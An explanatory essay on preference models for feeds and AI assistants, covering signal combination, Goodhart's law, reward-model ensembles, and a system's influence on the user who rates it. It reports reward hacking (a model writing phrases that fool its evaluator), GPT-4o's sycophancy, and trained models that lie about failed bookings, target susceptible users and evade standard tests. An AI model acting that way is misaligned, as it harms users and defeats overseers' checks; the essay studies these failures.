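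A direct question is more useful than usual when a user is new and has no history, which engineers call the cold-start problem. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people on a large social media platform how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. When they used the answers to help predict whether people returned the next day, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.86 for all users and from 0.63 to 0.70 for those with little history.

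Asking whether the video was worth the person's time, or matched their interests, did not significantly improve these predictions. Those questions could still be just as useful for a preference model, because returning isn't the same as being glad of the time spent. The result does show that survey questions can measure different things even when their answers are correlated. Answers to the question about returning had correlations of about 0.6 with answers to the other two. All engagement signals shared little information with these answers.

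New users can also predict what they will like. *You Know What You Will Like* found that people predicted their own later film ratings better than the recommender did. An app could show a new user ten video descriptions and ask which videos she expects to be glad she watched. Her guesses would give the model a starting point, and a few ratings the following week would show how far to trust them.

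## Why several signals are harder to game than one, and when they are not

A feed that shows our user the clips with the highest predicted endorsement also picks out the preference model's mistakes, because overrated clips are more likely than underrated ones to reach the top. Forethought hopes a mixture of data sources will guard against this. How well that works depends on whether the sources overrate the same clips.

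### The best of a thousand clips

Suppose true endorsement for 1,000 clips follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each signal equals the true value plus an error drawn from the same curve. A feed that ranked clips by their true values would pick one worth 3.24 on average. A feed that ranks them by a single signal, such as clicks, picks one worth only 2.29 on average. That clip's score on the signal averages 4.58, so half of its apparent value is error.

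In this example, for one signal or the average of several,

expected true value of the top clip = 3.24 / √(1 + error variance)

Averaging helps because it reduces the error variance. If there are J signals, each with an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

error variance of the mean = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this standard formula to study groups of AI judges. For the clips, the formula gives the following results.

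| The feed ranks by | Error variance | Expected true value of the top clip |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1 | 2.29 |
| Mean of three, errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.87 | 2.37 |
| Mean of three, independent errors | 0.33 | 2.81 |
| True value | 0 | 3.24 |

If the errors in three signals have a correlation of 0.8, the signals are together as informative as 1.15 independent ones, and adding more like them can never raise that figure above 1.25. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows the same levelling-off when developers combine AI evaluators. A developer who starts with clicks and adds a hundred signals with this correlation raises the top clip's expected value from 2.29 to about 2.4. Adding one signal with independent errors instead raises it to 2.65.

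Likes, comments and watch time probably share many errors, because a gripping clip raises all three. A rating given three days later, or a score from an interview rubric, should have different errors. Bakhshi and colleagues found that engagement shares little information with survey answers, which is encouraging, but two signals can also have little in common because one of them is mostly noise.

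### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation separates a proxy from its target. The loss in the table is what they call regressional. Any inexact measure produces it, so nobody can avoid it altogether, but it is fairly harmless. The clip with the highest score still has the highest expected value, and choosing from more clips still helps. The top-scoring clip of 10 is worth 1.09 on average, compared with 2.29 for the top-scoring clip of 1,000. Under the other three variants, choosing from more clips can make the result worse.

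In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the target over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. The developer may have fitted too simple a relationship, or the relationship itself may change beyond a certain point. For example, watching twenty minutes of cooking clips may show interest, while watching four hours of them may show that the user can't sleep. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 internal Facebook analysis that fits this pattern. Users called posts with the highest reach, especially the top 1–2%, "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more often.

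The causal variant arises when a developer raises the proxy without affecting whatever linked it to the target. For example, people with a free evening may have longer sessions and enjoy them more, but lengthening sessions doesn't give users more free time, so it need not make the sessions more enjoyable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for assistants. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

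The adversarial variant involves someone else with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them for the reward. Something similar happened on Facebook. In 2019 the company found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to repost copied material that had already attracted a lot of engagement.

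Combining signals directly reduces the regressional loss. It helps with the other variants of Goodhart's law only when the signals fail in different situations, or when whatever raises one signal does not affect the others.

### When one signal is badly wrong

Suppose the feed must choose between a car-park argument with a true value of −1 and a good cooking lesson that scores 2 on clicks, later ratings and the interview rubric. Clicks overrate the argument by 6, so it scores 5 on clicks. The other two signals are accurate and score it −1 each, so its mean score is 1. Ranking by clicks picks the argument, but ranking by the mean picks the lesson. The table also covers a larger click error and a trick that inflates every signal.

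| Rule | Argument, clicks wrong by 6 | Argument, clicks wrong by 12 | Argument, all three wrong by 6 | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks alone | 5 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Mean of three | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Minimum of three | −1 | −1 | 5 | 2 |

If the error is 12, the mean also picks the argument, but the minimum still picks the lesson. When all three signals are wrong by 6, no rule for combining them helps, because the scores match those of an excellent clip. This can happen when one person supplies every signal and the feed has influenced her.

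A weighted sum is still a single metric, and an item can reach the top by raising any part of it far enough. If clicks have a weight of w, the argument ranks first once its click error exceeds 3/w. That threshold is 3 for clicks alone and 9 for the mean of three signals, so extra signals raise the threshold without removing it.

Capping each signal limits the damage. If no signal could exceed 3, the argument's mean would never be higher than about 0.3, however large its click error. A feed like X's has caps in a sense, because predicted probabilities can't exceed 1. But the feed multiplies each probability by a weight, so a signal with a large weight can still add a lot to the score. At X's published weights, a like can add at most 0.5 points, while a 10% predicted chance that someone copies the link adds 2.

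#### How large errors can get

Errors of 6 or 12 hardly ever occur on the bell curve used above, where only about one error in a billion exceeds 6. Afrin and Shihab prove that if errors are no more prone to extremes than a bell curve with variance v, and average zero, then the top item of K is overrated on average by at most

√(2v × log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. For the mean of three independent signals this is about 2.1 with 1,000 clips and 3.0 with a million, so searching a thousand times as many clips adds less than a point to the limit.

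Heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are rare but not negligible, change this. Suppose that one clip in 1,000, regardless of its value, has a title so tempting that it gets an extra 10 points on clicks. The most-clicked of 100 clips is then worth about 1.6 on average, but the most-clicked of 1,000 is worth only about 1.0, because the larger pool will probably contain a clip with such a title, and that clip will nearly always win. Averaging clicks with two other signals cuts the bonus to 3.3 points. The average score of the best ordinary clip is 3.7, so a single clip with a tempting title now loses more often than not.

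In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the error. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation does nothing for the true goal and strong when it does harm. A developer therefore needs to know a signal's worst errors as well as its average error. A few hundred randomly chosen ratings would probably miss a fault that affects one clip in 1,000, even if the feed often ranked such clips first, so some of the rating questions should be about the clips that the feed ranks highest.

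### Sums, minimums, floors and held-back signals

The mean works best when all the signals are roughly right. With three independent signals, choosing by the minimum gives a clip worth about 2.7 on average, compared with 2.81 for the mean. The gap is small in this tidy example but can be larger in practice, because the minimum depends only on the lowest signal, even when that signal is wrong. If our user had forgotten to mention comedy in her interview, a sketch that scored 3 on clicks and 3 on later ratings might score 0 on her rubric, and choosing by the minimum would treat it as a dull clip. People who wanted to bury a post would also need to lower only one signal, for instance by reporting the post in large numbers.

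Taking the minimum also requires all the signals to use the same scale. A weak model's predictions stay close to the average because it has little information to base them on. If the predictions of later ratings never rose above 0.5, no clip could score higher, and the other signals would not affect how the best clips ranked.

Another rule takes the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement between the signals, such as half their variance. When clicks overrate the argument by 12, the argument scores 11, −1 and −1. The mean is 3 and the variance is 32, so its final score is −13 and the lesson wins. But this rule also penalises an item for doing especially well on one signal. A clip that scores 8 on later ratings and 2 on both other signals has a mean of 4 and a variance of 8, so its final score is 0. The lesson wins with a score of 2, even though the clip does at least as well on every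 signal.

A developer could instead set a floor on one signal and rank whatever passes, for example by excluding every clip with a predicted later rating below zero. That removes the argument however many clicks it attracts. But later ratings no longer matter above the floor, so if the feed then ranks by clicks, a clip worth 0.1 with a click error of 6 beats the lesson. It is also hard to decide where to set the floor, and clips that pass only because the model overrates them will collect just above it.

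The developer can also keep one signal out of the ranking and use it only to check the results. In the example with 1,000 clips, ranking by two signals lowers the top clip's expected value from 2.81 to 2.65. Over many such choices, the top clip averages 3.97 on the two ranking signals and 2.65 on the held-back signal, which matches its expected value. The feed loses a little quality, but the developer learns how much the ranking signals overestimate the clips chosen with them.

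This check weakens with use. A company that tries twenty versions of its feed and launches the one with the best held-back ratings has started to optimise those ratings too. Noise in the ratings can also mislead. If the two-signal mean has an error variance of 0.5 and the held-back rating has an error variance of 1, the difference between them has a variance of 1.5. A developer who took the rating as the truth would then overestimate the mean's error variance threefold. Afrin and Shihab show that two checks with unrelated errors solve this problem, because the covariance between the mean's differences from each check recovers the 0.5. For a feed, the checks could be a rating after three days and a comparison of whole evenings a month later, though a user's lasting opinion of herself could affect the errors in both.

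A reasonable design would probably rank by a sum of capped signals, set a low minimum for predicted later ratings, and keep some randomly collected ratings out of both the sum and the minimum. It would still fail against anything that scored well on every signal but that users would not endorse.

### Experiments with groups of reward models

Developers of language models have tested these rules more thoroughly than developers of feeds. They often train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this method using a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained groups of five smaller models on its choices, and in some tests they first reversed a quarter of those choices to imitate disagreement between people. They then used the smaller models to pick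 the best of up to 12,500 answers, and checked how the large model scored that answer.

With the reversed choices, true scores eventually fell when the researchers optimised the mean of the five models, but not when they used the minimum or penalised disagreement. Under those two rules, final performance was up to about 75% better than with a single model. When the researchers trained the assistant instead of picking among its answers, the two rules reduced the problem, but ended it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original assistant. With a single reward model, the drift penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the assistant learned noticeably less.

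The five models differed only in the random numbers used in the last stage of training. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues built some groups from models that had also learned language separately. They trained the reward models on people's preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. On a summarisation task, a larger model preferred the summary chosen by a single reward model to the original assistant's summary 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for a group that shared its early training and 90% for a group that didn't. Using the group's minimum score generally worked less well than the other rules for combining scores.

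Even the more varied groups of reward models shared some faults. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after training against the group, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the group rewarded quality, and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that a checker trained on the same preference data as the reward models detected less gaming than one that had never seen that data. A signal held back to check a preference model should therefore come from a different source, not just a different sample from the same source.

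#### Results from 2026

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics without giving it the right answers. Its reward depended on how likely an evaluator was to answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write sentences such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and the evaluator tended to answer "Yes".

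Replacing the evaluator with a group of four made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The researchers averaged the logarithms of the four probabilities, which gives a single very low probability far more influence than an ordinary average would, so the collapse suggests that the same phrases misled most or all of the evaluators.

A few correct answers worked much better. When the evaluator could see the true answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This supports anchoring a preference model with a small number of trusted ratings, but the experiment's conditions were more favourable. Retrospective ratings are less certain than the answer to a sum, and they can be much rarer. The user in our earlier example rates only one clip in 5,000, so ratings are 50 times rarer than true answers were in the 1% condition.

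In Afrin and Shihab's test, five AI judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The answer with the highest mean score was correct 10% of the time, while a perfect judge would have chosen correctly about 37% of the time. Five other rules, including the minimum and the penalty for disagreement, were correct between 7.5% and 10.8% of the time, and none was clearly better or worse than the mean. The test used a weak model to write the answers and a single small task, so it could easily have missed modest differences between the rules. Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points on average. In a separate test, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

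These results agree with a theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026). As developers add reward models from the same source, the trained assistant approaches the one they would get by training on the average of all possible reward models from that source. Using four times as many models roughly halves the remaining random error. If the average is biased, adding more models from the same source can't remove the bias.

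Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how stronger optimisation magnifies an error. If λ is the strength of the drift penalty, the ideal result of training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/λ). Overrating an answer by 1 point therefore multiplies its probability relative to accurately scored answers by about 2.7 when λ is 1, and by about 148 when λ is 0.2. Optimising less strongly limits the effect of such errors even when every signal shares the same fault, but it also makes improvements smaller where the signals are right.

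#### Why agreement proves little

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without outside evidence or further assumptions, developers cannot detect shared errors from how far the signals disagree. Three scores of 5 are equally consistent with a clip worth 5 that every signal scores correctly and a clip worth −1 that every signal overrates by 6. Disagreement does reveal errors that belong to one signal, but averaging already reduces these.

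### Goals that no signal covers

Signals can also agree because they all leave out the same thing. Suppose our user has nine spare half-hours in an evening to divide between cooking lessons, comedy and extra sleep, and the value of each activity to her is the square root of the number of half-hours she spends on it. The feed's signals cover only the lessons and the comedy.

| Half-hours of lessons, comedy and sleep | What the signals measure | True value |
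|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| 3, 3 and 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4.5, 4.5 and 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

At first the feed improves her evening, because she had been seeing too little of both. After that, every gain on the signals reduces her sleep, and she ends up worse off than when she started. More ratings would not reveal the problem, since she may like each video.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed this kind of omission in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* in 2020. In their model, the things a person values compete for limited resources, and the system's goal includes only some of them. They worked out the conditions under which optimising such a goal endlessly makes the person's situation arbitrarily bad. The loss can also be limited, as in the example above, where it stops when she has no extra sleep left to lose. They also showed that people can do better by updating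 the goal as they go, which is a reason to repeat interviews.

Economists call a related difficulty the multitask problem, after a 1991 analysis by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. An employer can measure some of a worker's tasks better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, higher pay for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. In their standard example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time on curiosity and creative thinking. Sometimes the employer does best to pay a fixed wage and ignore the scores, even though they contain real information.

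Someone who makes cooking videos can spend time testing a recipe once more or filming a more gripping opening. The opening brings in clicks that evening, but the platform learns whether the recipe works only days later, and from very few people. The best weight on clicks may be lower than their value as evidence of what users would endorse suggests, because the weight also affects what people make.

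### Creators who respond to the weights

In *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023), Milli, Pierson and Garg study how to weight user behaviours in a feed when creators adapt to the weights. They compare behaviours by how faithfully each reflects what users value, how hard it is for creators to manipulate, and how noisily the platform predicts it. In their model, users benefit from more weight on faithful behaviours that the platform can predict well. Creators waste less effort on manipulation when more weight goes to faithful behaviours that are hard to manipulate, so users and creators don't always want the same weights.

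A simpler calculation shows why spreading the weight across several signals can discourage gaming. Suppose a creator can raise a signal by a with effort a²/2, and this raises their ranking score by w × a, where w is the signal's weight. The gain in score minus the effort is largest when a = w, which raises the score by w².

- With one signal at a weight of 1, the creator lifts the score by 1.
- With three signals at a weight of one-third each and a separate trick for each, the total lift is 3 × 1/9, or one-third.
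- If a single trick raises all three signals at once, the lift is 1 again.

Spreading weight over several signals makes gaming less worthwhile because each trick gains a creator less but takes the same effort. This works only if creators need a different trick for each signal. A shocking opening probably raises clicks, watch time and comments together, so using all three gives a platform little protection. A rating collected three days later would protect it more, because a creator can hardly raise that rating without making a video that people are glad they watched.

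Surveys are also harder to game than engagement or user controls, both of which people can game, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A creator can't tell in advance which viewers a random survey will reach, and an organised group of fans can't volunteer to answer it. Creators could still ask all their viewers to give high ratings if a survey appears, so a platform that begins to rank by predicted survey answers should watch for such appeals.

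Publishing the weights makes gaming easier to plan. Creators on X, for example, can now see how much a copied link counts and ask their followers to copy links. Keeping the weights secret offers limited protection, since creators can learn what works by trial and error, and it stops outsiders from checking what the feed rewards. If a published weight leads to obvious gaming, a platform may do better to lower that weight than to hide it.

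### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An extra signal can also make a system easier to game. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the signals and checks the company had at the time.

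OpenAI already trained its models on several reward signals, covering whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written principles and popular with users. The update added another signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people gave in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

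An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a plain answer scores 1 on the main signal and 1 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0 on the main signal and 4 on thumbs. The plain answer wins on the main signal alone, but the flattering answer wins once thumbs make up more than a quarter of the total weight. Adding the second signal makes the result worse because thumbs have the larger error and reduce the weight of the signal that scored flattery lower. Thumbs are also immediate ratings, which hindsight simulation was designed to replace.

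Before the launch, OpenAI ran four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers in high-stakes situations | Did not stop the launch |
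| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI didn't measure sycophancy before launch, although it had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The company had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update because the results from users were positive, and later called this "the wrong call".

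The trial with users could not independently check the new signal, because it partly relied on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Flattery that earns a thumbs-up in training would earn one in the trial too. The experts' unease was the only evidence from a different source, and OpenAI overruled it. Their unease was vague and came from a few people, so the right decision was less clear then than it is now.

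After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI has not said how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and how much from the other changes, so the episode does not isolate the effect of adding a feedback signal. But it shows that a company with many signals and several checks could still release a model with an obvious fault.

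In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before each launch, and that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when user trials looked good. In the terms used above, it added a floor to a process that had let strong results on one measure offset doubts on another.

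## When the system influences the person who rates it

Clicks, later ratings and interview answers can have different errors, but they all come from the same user, and a feed she opens every evening can change her. If it changes what she likes, what she remembers or how she describes herself, all three signals may rise together, along with any rating the developer holds back as a check. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces behaviour that raises the score, and that may include changing the person who gives it.

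### Tastes that are easier to satisfy

Some tastes are easier to serve than others, because more content exists for them or because people who have them choose more predictably. Suppose cooking clips are worth 5 a week to our user. Clips of strangers arguing are worth only 1 a week for the first three weeks, but then she acquires a taste for them and they are worth 8. Over four weeks, the cooking clips are worth 20 in total and the arguments 11. Over ten weeks, the cooking clips are worth 50 and the arguments 59, so a recommender that plans that far ahead would score higher by changing her tastes. By then she may sincerely say that she is glad of the arguments, and her later ratings will agree with her clicks.

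Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating how a recommender would shift users' preferences before a company launches it. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can infer a user's current preferences and predict her next choice. They then simulate her use of the new recommender by repeating a cycle in which the recommender shows some items, the simulated user picks one, and the model updates her preferences.

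A baseline is needed to judge the result. The researchers use two: the preferences she started with, and those she would have developed with a feed of randomly chosen items, which they call natural. The recommender's new goal is

value by her current preferences + value by her starting preferences + value by her natural preferences

If her natural preferences would have stayed as they were, ten weeks of arguments now score 59 + 10 + 10 = 79, and ten weeks of cooking score 150.

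Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose tastes could drift towards regions where their choices became more predictable.

| Recommender | Value by preferences at the time | By starting preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term planning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

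Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, but with items that users would not have valued at all given their original tastes. Even the recommender that didn't plan ahead shifted tastes somewhat. The penalty largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalized recommender did well in the last two columns partly because it was trained on those measures.

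These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers used their learned model instead, it still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised one's total across the three measures at 7.2, when the true total was 3.4. A developer relying on the model would have underestimated the harm. The researchers also designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from shifting users' tastes, and they note that this won't be true everywhere. Nobody yet knows how large such shifts are on real platforms.

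The penalty doesn't distinguish harmful shifts from welcome ones. If the cooking lessons gave our user a taste for fermenting vegetables, the lessons would be penalised for it.

It can also be hard to tell whether a recommender has created a taste or discovered one. Luo and colleagues think the sleep reminders uncovered an existing taste for celebrity videos, and support this by comparing users who had previously seen more of this content with those who had seen less. But for any one user, a log showing more celebrity videos after the reminders fits either explanation.

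### Memories and interview answers

A later rating depends on what the user remembers, and the system often provides the reminder. An app could describe Monday's clip to our user as "two men argue over a parking space" or as "a street comedy that made you laugh". Before asking whether its letter was any good, an assistant could mention that the landlord replied within a week. If a developer chose the reminders that led to the highest ratings, they would end up choosing flattering ones, and ratings would rise without any change in the clips or the letters.

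In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues measured how far questions can alter memory. They showed a silent video of a robbery to 200 people in four groups. Three of the groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though they had come on foot. The table gives the share of the five false details that people later remembered as real.

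| Questioning | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that responded to each answer | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The researchers instructed the last chatbot to agree with people and elaborate on what they said, which a well-designed interviewer would not do. They also tested memory for facts, not judgements of value. Still, a retrospective rating depends on remembering facts such as how an evening went, and waiting a week did not remove the false memories.

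Reflective interviews carry the same risk. An interviewer that answers "learning clearly matters to you" confirms a flattering description before testing it. If the next interview opens by reading the old rubric aloud, the user may accept it only because it sounds familiar. A developer can reduce this risk by asking for the rating before giving any recap, and by starting some repeat interviews without the rubric to see whether the same preferences come up.

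### Users who are easy to please

Average ratings rise when dissatisfied users leave, but a company can correct for that by continuing to survey them. A system that identifies which users are easy to please and treats them differently is harder to detect. Suppose 70% of users of every kind approve of an honest answer, while flattery wins approval from all of the 2% who are susceptible to it and from 10% of the rest. Flattering everyone would cut approval to about 12%, but flattering only the susceptible users would raise it from 70% to 70.6%. The company would hardly notice such a small gain, but training would reward the system every time it flattered one of those users.

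Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that this happens with simulated users. They took a language model with ordinary safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another model playing the users. Within a few rounds it learned to support harmful plans when users wanted support, and to say a booking had succeeded when it had failed. When only 2% of users in a therapy-like setting rewarded bad advice, the model learned to give those users bad advice while advising everyone else properly.

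Safeguards helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety data barely reduced the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying, but it then learned to talk users out of booking. The model trained with 2% susceptible users was indistinguishable from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

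Susceptible users were probably easier to spot in the simulation than in real life, because the researchers gave them backgrounds implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. They report that the result didn't depend on that exact cue. They didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons. The above-average rate of thumbs-up for disempowering conversations with Claude suggests that real feedback creates a similar incentive, but it doesn't show that any company's model has learned to target susceptible people.

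Newer work shows that current models can exploit what users disclose when they are instructed to promote a particular option. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote whichever of two options the model would not normally recommend. In one case, an airline customer choosing between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund mentioned that money was extremely tight, and the assistant cited this as a reason to take the voucher.

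Fourteen of the models promoted the hidden goal. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve of the fourteen used customers' distress or money troubles to promote the goal. Among the nine open models, exploitative replies were 10.4 percentage points more common when customers mentioned money trouble than when they said money was no issue. Customers who said they understood little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who claimed to know it well.

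These models followed an instruction, so the study doesn't show that training on feedback would lead them to do the same. But a preference model would already hold many such disclosures. Later ratings might not expose the problem. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers with a hidden objective raised people's odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

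### Which version of the user should judge

If a system can change what someone endorses, its developer has to decide whether to count the person's endorsement before, during or after the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out this problem formally. A standard model of an AI system that learns from reward uses one fixed function to score every outcome, but in this paper's model the function depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

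The simplest example is Bob, whose feed can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Before he is converted, he rates each conspiracy video he is shown at −100. Afterwards, he rates each one at +100. If the system adds up the ratings he gives at the time, converting him increases the total once he has been shown three videos. If it uses only his judgement at the end, one video is enough, because by then he approves of having been converted. This is a difficulty for preference models based on retrospective ratings, because waiting removes the effect of momentary impulses but also gives any lasting influence time to change the user's judgement.

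Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that a developer might choose, and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The user's at the start | Can stop her from changing her mind |
| The user's, as it would have developed without the system | Gives no credit for helping her improve on that |
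| The user's at each moment, with influence forbidden | May leave little the system can do |
| The user's right now, with no planning ahead | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| One "correct" version of the user | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version she could become | May permit only doing nothing |

Acting on a person's initial preferences can even lead to a result that nobody wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that acted on his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

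The last goal allows influence only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system. Our user might still learn to mend clothes, since neither her present nor her later self would object. Bob's two selves disagree, so the system could not influence him. That seems right for Bob, but the same numbers could describe a man who dreads swimming lessons and would be delighted once he could swim. We therefore can't tell from the formal model which influence is legitimate.

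### The authority of reflection

The case for trusting a person's reflective judgment is that she makes it knowing how things turned out. She can also weigh the comedy against the lost sleep, while on impulse she responds only to the clip on the screen. People often prefer their reflective judgment to their impulses, as when they set limits on their own phone use. Philosophers such as Roderick Firth and Richard Brandt developed a stronger version of this idea, in which what is good or right depends on what a suitably informed and impartial judge would favour.

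Critics reply that reflection also has faults. When people stop to think, they often name what their family or profession admires, so our user may say "learning" because it sounds better than "laughing". They can also be wrong about what is good for them. And their hopes adapt to what is available, as the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued about people living in poor or oppressive conditions. Someone whose feed has shown her hardly anything from friends for years may sincerely say she is content with posts from strangers.

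Another objection is that impulsive pleasures count too. Our user was as much herself when she laughed at the first car-park argument as when she filled in the survey, and she enjoyed it at the time. This is a good argument against a feed of only worthy material, but a weaker one against using endorsement as the standard, because a person can think over an idle evening and still endorse it. Reflection misjudges such pleasures mainly when the questions are worded in a way that encourages her to apologise for them.

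Sorting good preferences from bad ones also requires a standard. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that economists set aside choices people make under addiction, and that others correct preferences for bias or appeal to preferences about preferences. Each method relies on ideas about what matters that don't come from the preferences being sorted. Similarly, a developer who gives a user's later rating more weight than an earlier click has already made a value judgement.

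Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude that preferences are the wrong target. They argue that people build their preferences out of reasons and values, and that a ranking of options leaves those reasons out. Some preferences change because a person learns more, and a system could allow for this by estimating what she would want if she were better informed. But preferences also change when people drift, adapt or deliberately take up a new way of life. In those cases neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed, so an instruction to satisfy a person's preferences doesn't specify which ones to satisfy.

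Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. It would admit uncertainty about what the user wants and help her understand a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. It would also let her values grow without manipulating them, and respect other people's interests. They still accept learned preferences as a guide in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another.

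This gives a clear reason not to convert Bob, even though the converted Bob would be pleased. For a feed, it suggests keeping the preference model as evidence of what the user values and banning manipulation in a separate rule that no amount of predicted endorsement can outweigh. However, somebody has to define manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have everyone affected negotiate such standards, which is fair but slow, and a company has to launch its product in the meantime.

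### The charge of paternalism

A feed that hides items a user would click on, because a model predicts she will regret it, may seem paternalistic. The usual reply is that no feed is neutral, since something has to come first on the list and ranking by clicks also shapes what people do. A preference model at least uses the user's own judgement as its standard, rather than the company's view of a good life.

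That reply works only to the extent that the model is right about her. It may wrongly predict that she will regret a video, and she may have changed since she last gave a rating. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI system that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering her, even if its intentions are good. When Williams and colleagues had the models they trained reason before answering, the models almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

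Much depends on how easily the user can overrule the system. A message at ten o'clock that offers "stop here" and "not tonight" leaves the decision with her, while silently removing everything after ten takes it away unless she asked for that. People can reasonably hand over some decisions, as they do when they install an app blocker, provided they know what they have handed over and can take it back.

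Forethought similarly distinguishes tools that inform people's choices from "fallen angels" that constrain or manipulate them. It also suggests that "catching silly mistakes" might be a better way to present a warning system than "enhancing human judgement". That might make the system more welcome, but the objection remains because the system still has to decide what counts as a mistake.

### Safeguards and their gaps

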